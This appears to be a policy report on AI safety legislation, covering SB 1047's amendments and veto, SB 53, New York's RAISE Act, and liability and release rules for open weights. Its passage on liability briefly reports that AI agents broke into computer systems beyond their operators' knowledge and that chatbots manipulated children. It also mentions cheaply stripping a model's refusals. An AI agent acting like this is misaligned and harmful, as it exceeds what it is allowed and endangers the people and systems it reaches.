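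Pluribus News reports that opponents of another bill used the appropriations process in the same session. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harm to children had won unanimous votes. The Senate Appropriations Committee then lowered the fines and raised the legal threshold, in amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations, and Lowenthal shelved the bill.

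SB 1047 passed the appropriations committee, but Wiener had to make concessions. He announced the main amendments on 15 August. The best guide to them is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who was then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It presents the amendments as a response to industry, academic and open-source "stakeholders" and does not name who asked for each one. The table compares Calvin's account with Anthropic's requests. "Fine-tuning" means training an existing model further.

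| Clause before August | Who asked for the change, and what they wanted | Clause after August | Request met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division oversees developers | Anthropic: abolish it and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished, but the Government Operations Agency takes over thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors | In part |
| Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Anthropic: remove the reference to perjury. Chamber of Progress had also attacked it | A statement of compliance to the Attorney General, without the perjury clause | In full |
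| The state can seek civil penalties when nobody has been harmed | Anthropic: only for a missing, unused or falsely described protocol, or an imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, but the state can still seek a court order earlier | In part |
| Developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Anthropic: make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as a factor | In full |
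| Developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Anthropic: delete. Start-ups and larger companies had also complained | Deleted | In full |
| Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations creates a new covered model | Anthropic: set the line at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | A permanent $10 million minimum | In part |
| A court can order a developer to delete a model's weights | Anthropic: let the developer keep a few highly secured copies | The bill no longer mentions deletion | In part |
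| Developers specify their safety tests before training | Anthropic: less precise requirements, and not so early | Developers record specific tests before release | In part |
| Developers file their protocols with the Division | Anthropic: publish a redacted version instead | Developers publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General | In part |
| Contractors have whistleblower duties of their own | Anthropic: remove them | Contractors can use the developer's internal process | In part |
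| Broad protection for whistleblowing employees | Anthropic: protect only reports about the protocol | Still broad | Not at all |
| Developers report incidents within 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | 72 hours | Not at all |
| Cloud companies check the identity of large customers | Anthropic: delete | Kept | Not at all |

Anthropic got 3 of these 13 requests in full, 7 in part and 3 not at all. If each partial success counts as half, its preference attainment is 6.5 out of 13, or 50 per cent. This crude score matches the company's own opinion. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". But the requests weren't equally important. The limits on penalties changed what the state could do to a careless developer before an accident, but the bill would have worked in much the same way without the uniform price list.

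The score does not show that Anthropic caused the changes. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* had already warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, and CalChamber had complained of "potential criminal liability" in June. The evidence of Anthropic's influence is stronger for the clause on the quality of a developer's protocol, because Anthropic specifically requested it and the idea came from its own liability plan. The fine-tuning threshold also resembles Anthropic's request. For a model that cost $100 million, both formulas set the threshold at $10 million. For one that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have set it at $100 million, so the bill's lower threshold would have covered more of the companies that adapt very large models.

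Wiener had promised the committee in June that he would expand the protections for whistleblowers, which helps explain why he refused to narrow them for Anthropic in August. Some of the August changes also added duties that Anthropic had not asked for. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

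These concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this. The members of Congress who had complained to Newsom acknowledged the improvements, but House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August. Before the changes, a Meta representative had told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the bill was "a really hard bill to red line and fix". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued on 23 August, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill.

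Wiener may have needed the amendments to hold his majority. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the new text 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine even though the bill was now weaker, probably because of the campaign against it. Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters, who in its view had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

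### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". According to Legal Dive, he accepted that California might have to act alone, but only on the basis of "empirical evidence and science".

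Supporters were baffled by Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models. Opponents had spent months demanding that it leave small developers alone, and the sponsors had gladly agreed. Astral Codex Ten doubted that "a single person in the world" wanted a veto because the bill covered too few models. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, attacked the other half of Newsom's reasoning. He thought it was madness to let companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then restrict how people use them, because nobody could enforce the restrictions.

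Newsom's point about small models had some basis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that a model trained with a tenth of SB 1047's compute threshold might one day be capable of critical harm. The best evidence that this was not his decisive reason for vetoing the bill is that he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, reserves its heavier duties for large companies, and takes no more account of the setting in which people use a model than SB 1047 did.

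SB 53 also has much lighter duties, which suggests that the phrase about "stringent standards" came closest to his real objection. He may have decided on the merits that the standards were too stringent. The companies and politicians who lobbied him may also have persuaded him, or made it risky to disagree.

The theory that donors decided the bill's fate comes mainly from the bill's supporters. Astral Codex Ten names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021, helped organise technology companies against the recall, and "apparently lobbied against the bill". Conway had access to Newsom, who had reason to be grateful to him. But the post relies on anonymous sources and cites no conversation between the two men about SB 1047, and its author admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared.

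Newsom also had an economic reason, apart from donations, to side with the industry. California is home to 35 of the top 50 AI companies, according to Pluribus News. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, correctly predicted the veto, arguing that Newsom saw technology as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Kovacevich was lobbying for a veto, so he had an interest in making one look inevitable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made a similar appeal, calling the bill premature and a threat to American progress.

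Opposition from Democrats in Congress made it safer for Newsom, a Democratic governor, to veto a bill that Democrats had written. Several California members wrote to him on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed the bill publicly. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, both the letter and Pelosi's statement drew on an article by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist. The passage adds that Li's start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of his advisers on AI. He therefore trusted an expert whom the bill's opponents also trusted, but this doesn't show that their letter changed his mind. He could have chosen Li, a leading researcher, for her expertise alone.

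The opponents' arguments seem to have reached Newsom. In June CalChamber had complained that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and his remark about high-risk settings is very close to this. It would take internal drafts and meeting records to establish whether he adopted the argument because he found it convincing or because it suited him. The legislature did not try to override his veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

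### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group that would advise the state on frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. SB 1047 had included versions of all these measures. The report did not recommend that bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

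Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he introduced in January 2025, before the report appeared. Its first substantial version contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Soon after the veto, Ball had advised supporters to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, suggesting audits, whistleblower protections and transparency as candidates. Wiener's new approach was close to this advice, though there is no evidence that he took it from Ball. The Senate passed that narrow bill unanimously in May. In July, after the report came out, Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports that became the core of the law.

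Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Calvin, who had moved to Encode, worked on both bills. The sponsors therefore knew which of SB 1047's clauses had caused the most trouble, and they left those out of SB 53. In September, opponents got the audits removed and the maximum penalty cut. This final round of lobbying was more damaging than it looks, because it weakened a bill that already lacked those clauses.

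SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal in letting large developers write their own safety plans, but it leaves out the proposal's shared liability for a catastrophe. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, a deadline that Anthropic had requested and Wiener had refused a year earlier.

CalCompute survived only as a plan for a computer. According to the bill text from the California Legislature, a consortium will draw up the plan and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the state provides the money. Economic Security California Action thus kept its project in both bills.

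### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, while California's experts were still at work. The version New York's legislature passed in June was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, banned unreasonably risky releases, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

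Governor Hochul then had until the end of the year to decide. The industry lobbied against the bill, and meanwhile Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing almost the whole text with California's. Bores and Gounardes resisted, and in December they and Hochul agreed to start from the Californian law and add to it. They dropped the prohibition on release, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. They also secured a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail", where California requires only their "approach", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, to be funded by large developers.

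The case shows how one compromise can weaken the next. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no milder law to copy and might have had to choose between signing the stronger bill and vetoing it. But SB 53 may also have helped New York get a law at all, since a governor who disliked the bill might have let it die if no other state had passed a similar law.

By the time Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, two large states had already accepted the frontier-safety approach, so Illinois legislators had working models to follow. The approach's spread to Illinois is good evidence that it had taken hold, but the precedents make it hard to tell how strong the advocates there were.

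### The return of the auditors

California returned to AI audits in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed both bills. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to evaluate the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. Her committee had made audits compulsory in SB 1047 two years earlier.

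In an earlier version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have chosen the private bodies after judging whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Anthropic had promoted the idea of private regulators well before legislators adopted it. In August 2024 it suggested to Newsom "a system of private regulators who are incentivized to prevent catastrophes", citing a 2023 paper by its co-founder Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield. SB 813's other supporters, including Hinton and Bengio, had their own reasons for backing the bill.

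Developers can support these laws more easily than SB 1047 because the laws regulate auditors and encourage more people to become auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire one. The laws could still strengthen the case for compulsory audits later. In 2024 opponents could reasonably say that the auditing profession barely existed, but that argument will be weaker once the state has approved some auditors.

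### Whether advocates set the agenda

Supporters of SB 1047 often say that their arguments prevailed even though the bill failed. Their critics on the left and some disappointed allies say that industry reduced binding duties to disclosure. Whether either claim is right depends on what happened to the bill's main ideas.

| Idea in SB 1047 | What had become of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with a revenue test in place of a cost test |
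| Written safety protocol | Kept; large developers must publish and follow their own |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days in SB 53, 72 hours in the RAISE Act |
| Whistleblower protections | Kept in SB 53 |
| CalCompute | Reduced to a plan in SB 53, if the state funds it |
| New regulator | Given up in California in August 2024; New York is creating an office |
| Compulsory outside audits | Removed from SB 53; California regulates auditors instead |
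| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Given up |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Given up in California; removed from the RAISE Act |
| Ability to shut a model down | Given up |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Given up |

Good evidence supports the claim about the agenda. Newsom commissioned the experts because he had a bill to veto, the experts endorsed much of its content, and Wiener used their report to write SB 53. Each step is documented and dated. However, the sponsors didn't invent all of the ideas. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and by May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic reminded Wicks. The sponsors' own achievement was getting a state legislature to treat these promises as enforceable.

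The claim about disclosure is right about the direction of the change. SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for whether their precautions were adequate, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their precautions and follow them. The penalties are also smaller. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation. For a model that cost $100 million, that would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. After the veto, Wiener complained that companies would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. SB 53 does legally bind companies to their published commitments, but a company with a poor plan can comply by following it.

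"Industry" is too broad a term for who was responsible for these changes. CalChamber opposed any state law but failed to prevent one, while Anthropic wanted a law with a liability clause and got one without it. Newsom vetoed the bill containing the duty of care and the ban on dangerous releases, and the sponsors chose not to ask for either again. The evidence that lobbyists influenced the removal of audits from SB 53 is stronger, because the committee attributed that round of changes to opponents' concerns. In New York, Hochul insisted on the Californian text after months of industry lobbying.

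The sponsors could have insisted on the stronger duties, but they would then have needed either six more votes in the Assembly or a different governor. California would have had no frontier AI law until they got one or the other. SB 53 was probably the better option for people who feared a catastrophe, though New York's experience suggests that it also led to a weaker law in the next state.

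## Liability for harm done with a model

When California's legislators wrote SB 53, they left out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. That duty was a form of liability, meaning legal responsibility for causing harm or breaking a rule. One argument for it, explained in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for dangers before it releases a model.

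### Four forms of liability

Civil suits over AI agents will most likely be for negligence, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. The victim has to prove the defect. When the complaint is about a product's design, American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

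Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm no matter how careful it was. Courts traditionally apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The victim still has to prove that the activity caused the harm.

A legislature can also write a duty into a statute and have the attorney general enforce it. Victims may have no right to sue under such a law, but the state can often act before anyone gets hurt.

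| Form | Who usually sues | What they must prove | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | Carelessness that caused the harm | Yes |
| Product liability | The injured person | A defect that caused the harm | Yes |
| Strict liability | The injured person | That the activity caused the harm | Yes |
| Statutory duty | The attorney general | A breach of the statute | Only if the statute says so |

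American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes. The Future of Life Institute wants legislators to settle the question. Its model bill for the states, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), cites inconsistent results when courts apply product law to software.

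For catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable, on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous. In its summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies keep the evidence about training and safety choices to themselves.

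Strict liability isn't the only answer to that problem. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence and borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. A victim could then win without seeing the company's files, and a developer could still try to show that it had been careful.

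### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
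- other grave harms of comparable severity.

A covered model, or a derivative of one, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model, so a developer couldn't excuse itself just because a rival's covered model gave the same answer.

Until August 2024 the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. It defined this phrase only by stating that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Amendments then replaced it with "reasonable care", a term from negligence law that judges have interpreted for well over a century. This shifted the emphasis from the model's safety to the developer's conduct. A court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's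 safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

The change was smaller than it sounds. The bill still separately prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer with good paperwork could still have violated it.

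The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before it hurt anyone. To collect a civil penalty, the state had to show that the violation had caused death, bodily harm, or property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm didn't have to be a *critical* harm, so a single death caused by a developer ignoring its own protocol could have been enough. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages. Victims could not sue under the bill, though they kept their rights under existing law.

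SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and can do so even if nobody was harmed. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

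If a developer's framework promises to test whether a model can help with pathogens and the developer skips the test, California can fine the company under SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless. But if the framework never promised an adequate test and somebody then uses the model in an attack, the developer may still have complied with SB 53. The victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

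### The open-source objection

Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047, argued that no developer could predict every use of a model. Open-source developers have particular reason to worry, because they can't control what people do with the weights they publish. If the law makes them pay for what those users do, nobody can insure or price the risk, so developers will stop publishing.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, lists strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced weights as an option for Congress because a company can't restrict misuse once the weights are out. On this view, deciding whether to publish the weights is the developer's last chance to prevent the harm, so the law should influence that decision.

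Under ordinary tort law, people can be liable for harm done by a wrongdoer they don't control. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A builder who leaves explosives in an unlocked shed can be liable for what a thief does with them. Courts also don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact event, only the general kind of harm. A developer whose own tests showed that a model gave useful help with pathogens would struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable.

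In other cases, the developer could argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on legal defences, warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee. The law that followed stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute foreseeability and causation. If a stranger retrained a harmless model on dangerous data, the model's publisher would have good arguments on both points. The publisher would also escape liability if the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a textbook or an older model.

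SB 1047 was harsher than this in one respect, because it held the original developer responsible for modified versions of a model until someone else spent at least $10 million, and a great deal of computing, on further training. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the developer's duty of care extended to versions that users had altered in this way.

The premise about insurance depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a publisher's exposure grows with the number of users, however careful the publisher is. Insurers have almost no past losses on which to base a premium, and a single flaw could affect thousands of copies at once. Under a duty of reasonable care, the publisher pays only if it failed to do what a careful developer would have done. It can budget for tests and safeguards, though it also has to allow for legal fees and the chance that a court rules wrongly.

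Supporters of SB 1047 relied on this reply, which works for most models but less well for the few that are really dangerous. If a skilled user can remove any safeguard, a court may decide that the only careful choice was to keep the weights private, and the duty then effectively bans publication. Whether that result counts against the law or serves its purpose depends on how much the model adds to existing dangers.

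Publication in general would not necessarily stop, because most published models were far below SB 1047's cost threshold. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody knows how Meta or another large publisher would have responded. A company might have kept its most capable model closed and continued to publish smaller ones.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a name Steven Shavell gave it in 1986.

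Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. A firm worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $50 million, or $50,000. The firm bears 0.5 per cent of the risk it creates, and the public bears the rest.

| Value of the developer | Most it can lose | Its expected loss | Share of the expected harm |
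|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 million | 10% |
| $10 billion or more | $10 billion | $10 million | 100% |

Now suppose the firm could halve the danger by spending $1 million on tests and safeguards. This would prevent $5 million in expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the small firm only $25,000 in expected damages. If firms cared only about money, the small firm wouldn't spend the $1 million, but a developer worth $10 billion would.

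A negligence rule works slightly better here. If the same precautions cost $30,000, the small firm still wouldn't take them under strict liability, because they would save it only $25,000. Under a negligence rule, taking them would free the firm from liability and save it $50,000. If the precautions cost $1 million, neither rule would give the firm enough reason to take them.

Compulsory insurance could fix this in principle. A policy covering the full $10 billion would cost at least $10 million, so if the insurer halved the premium for a safer model, the firm would save at least $5 million by spending the $1 million. But nobody knows the true probability of the harm. If it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Even a $10 million premium is a fifth of the small firm's value, so requiring insurance could stop it from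 releasing the model. The open-source objection is therefore stronger against compulsory insurance than against SB 1047.

Without such a requirement, liability bears most heavily on the companies that can afford to pay. This gives a rich developer reason to be careful but leaves a small one freer to take risks with other people's safety. Companies can also deliberately limit what they would have to pay by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have let courts disregard a corporate structure designed to avoid liability.

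A large developer can afford to compensate victims for some harms, but a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars would bankrupt almost any developer. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm starts from a similar premise, that the damage could exceed what any "victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb or insure". Many developers couldn't absorb or insure it either, so making them liable would not guarantee that victims got paid.

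When the possible harm is very large or the developer is small, liability is thus a poor substitute for rules that apply before release. But SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. A small company that built a very dangerous model would have little to fear from either kind of law. The cost of training such a model makes this unlikely for now, but it becomes more plausible as computing gets cheaper.

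The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault, and considers ways to combine them. A fund could pay victims when a bankrupt developer could not. But if every company contributed the same amount regardless of its record, the fund would not reward care.

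### Bills on rogue agents

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in the law on hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but it generally requires intentional access. According to Dickinson Wright, intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes it as settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. But attributing an act to a company doesn't prove that the company intended it. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that nobody would be held responsible for some acts that would be criminal if a person committed them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

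Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Under their bill, the hacking law would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Murphy said executives would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders. The developers' duty is close to a negligence standard, but the criminal penalties are much harsher than anything in SB 1047.

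Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A week earlier Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had urged senators to adopt that standard, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The open-source objection applies more strongly to Trahan's draft than to Hawley and Murphy's bill, because a publisher could take reasonable care and still have to pay for harm.

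Hawley's main obstacle is his own party. At the hearing where Ohm testified, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. If Weil is right about the gap, their approach requires amending existing law, which the two bills attempt to do.

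In the meantime, two suits against OpenAI will test existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the nonprofits that reportedly received OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, has sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. OpenAI is fighting the nonprofit's suit and points out that it held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

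### Bills on AI products

Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 in response to parents who had told the Senate that chatbots had manipulated and abused children who later died. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let the Justice Department, state attorneys general and individuals sue developers, as Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* (2025) explains. Victims would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

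Encode, the political-reform group Issue One and the AI company Bria supported the bill, as did the Center for Humane Technology in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. Adam Billen of Encode said it would hold AI to the standards that already apply to "cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill, arguing in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that it would set back American AI and the economy.

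The bill limits a developer's strict liability when a deployer has made a major unauthorised change, according to PolicyRisk. This limit may not protect publishers of open weights, because an open-source licence permits changes that a closed developer can forbid in its contract. A court might therefore say that a user who removed the safeguards was authorised to do so. If the drafters want to protect these publishers, they should make the limit depend on whether the change caused the harm.

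Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would treat deployers who substantially modify a product as its developers, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026). It would also invalidate contracts that unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can leave a small company paying for a flaw it cannot find or fix.

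Other legislators want to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", according to NBC News. The bill gives no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. Exchanging immunity for disclosure makes some sense when a doctor can check an answer before acting on it, but it would make little sense for catastrophic misuse, where no trained professional checks the model's output before it is used to harm someone.

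Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them. Crowell & Moring nevertheless listed the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act among the proposals likely to shape the new Congress.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU has already chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or the loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive therefore addresses the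 Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence without classifying AI as ultra-hazardous.

Consumer groups wanted the wider rules, and much of the software industry resisted them. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, ended better for the industry. It would have made fault easier to prove in negligence-type claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

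The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for any resulting defect and the volunteer who wrote the code is not. This answers the open-source objection well for hobbyists and university researchers, who can publish without being liable for what a business later does with their work.

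The directive's exemption for non-commercial free and open-source software offers much less to a large company that publishes weights. Supplying software is clearly commercial if the company charges for it, and can be if the company requires users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services would have trouble arguing that it had no commercial purpose. The directive also describes free and open-source software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a licence like Llama's, which makes the largest firms ask for permission, might not qualify.

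## Release rules and why open weights make them hard

A release rule is a condition that a developer must meet before or after making a model available. Legislators write these rules to prevent harm, whereas liability mostly takes effect after a model has hurt someone. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can meet most of these conditions at any time, because it can change or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights has to do most of the work of complying before release.

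### Six kinds of release rule

| What the rule demands | Example | What the developer can still do once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | SB 53 | Update the plan, though new safeguards won't reach old copies |
| Test before release | SB 1047 | Test again, but too late to withhold the model |
| Refrain from release above a stated risk | SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act | Stop offering downloads, while existing copies circulate |
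| Keep the power to shut the model down | SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act | Shut down the copies it runs itself |
| Answer for derivative models | SB 1047 | Pay penalties, but not supervise the people who make the changes |
| Obtain a licence | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest | Lose its permission, with no effect on downloaded copies |

An open developer can write a safety plan and run tests as easily as a closed one, but it may need to run different tests. The final text of SB 1047 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. In effect, a company planning to publish its weights would have had to test the model with its refusals removed.

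SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace a critical harm back to the model that caused it. A developer that keeps its model closed can search its own logs, but one that publishes the weights has no logs for copies running on other people's machines. The drafters made some allowance for this by adding the qualifier "to the extent reasonably possible".

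A ban on risky releases applies just before release, the last moment when the developer controls every copy, so it suits open weights better than any rule that depends on later action. It also does the most damage if a court misjudges the risk. The RAISE Act contained such a ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but the December agreement with Governor Hochul removed the ban. Large developers must now describe in a detailed framework how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state has little to enforce if that framework sets no limit on publishing weights.

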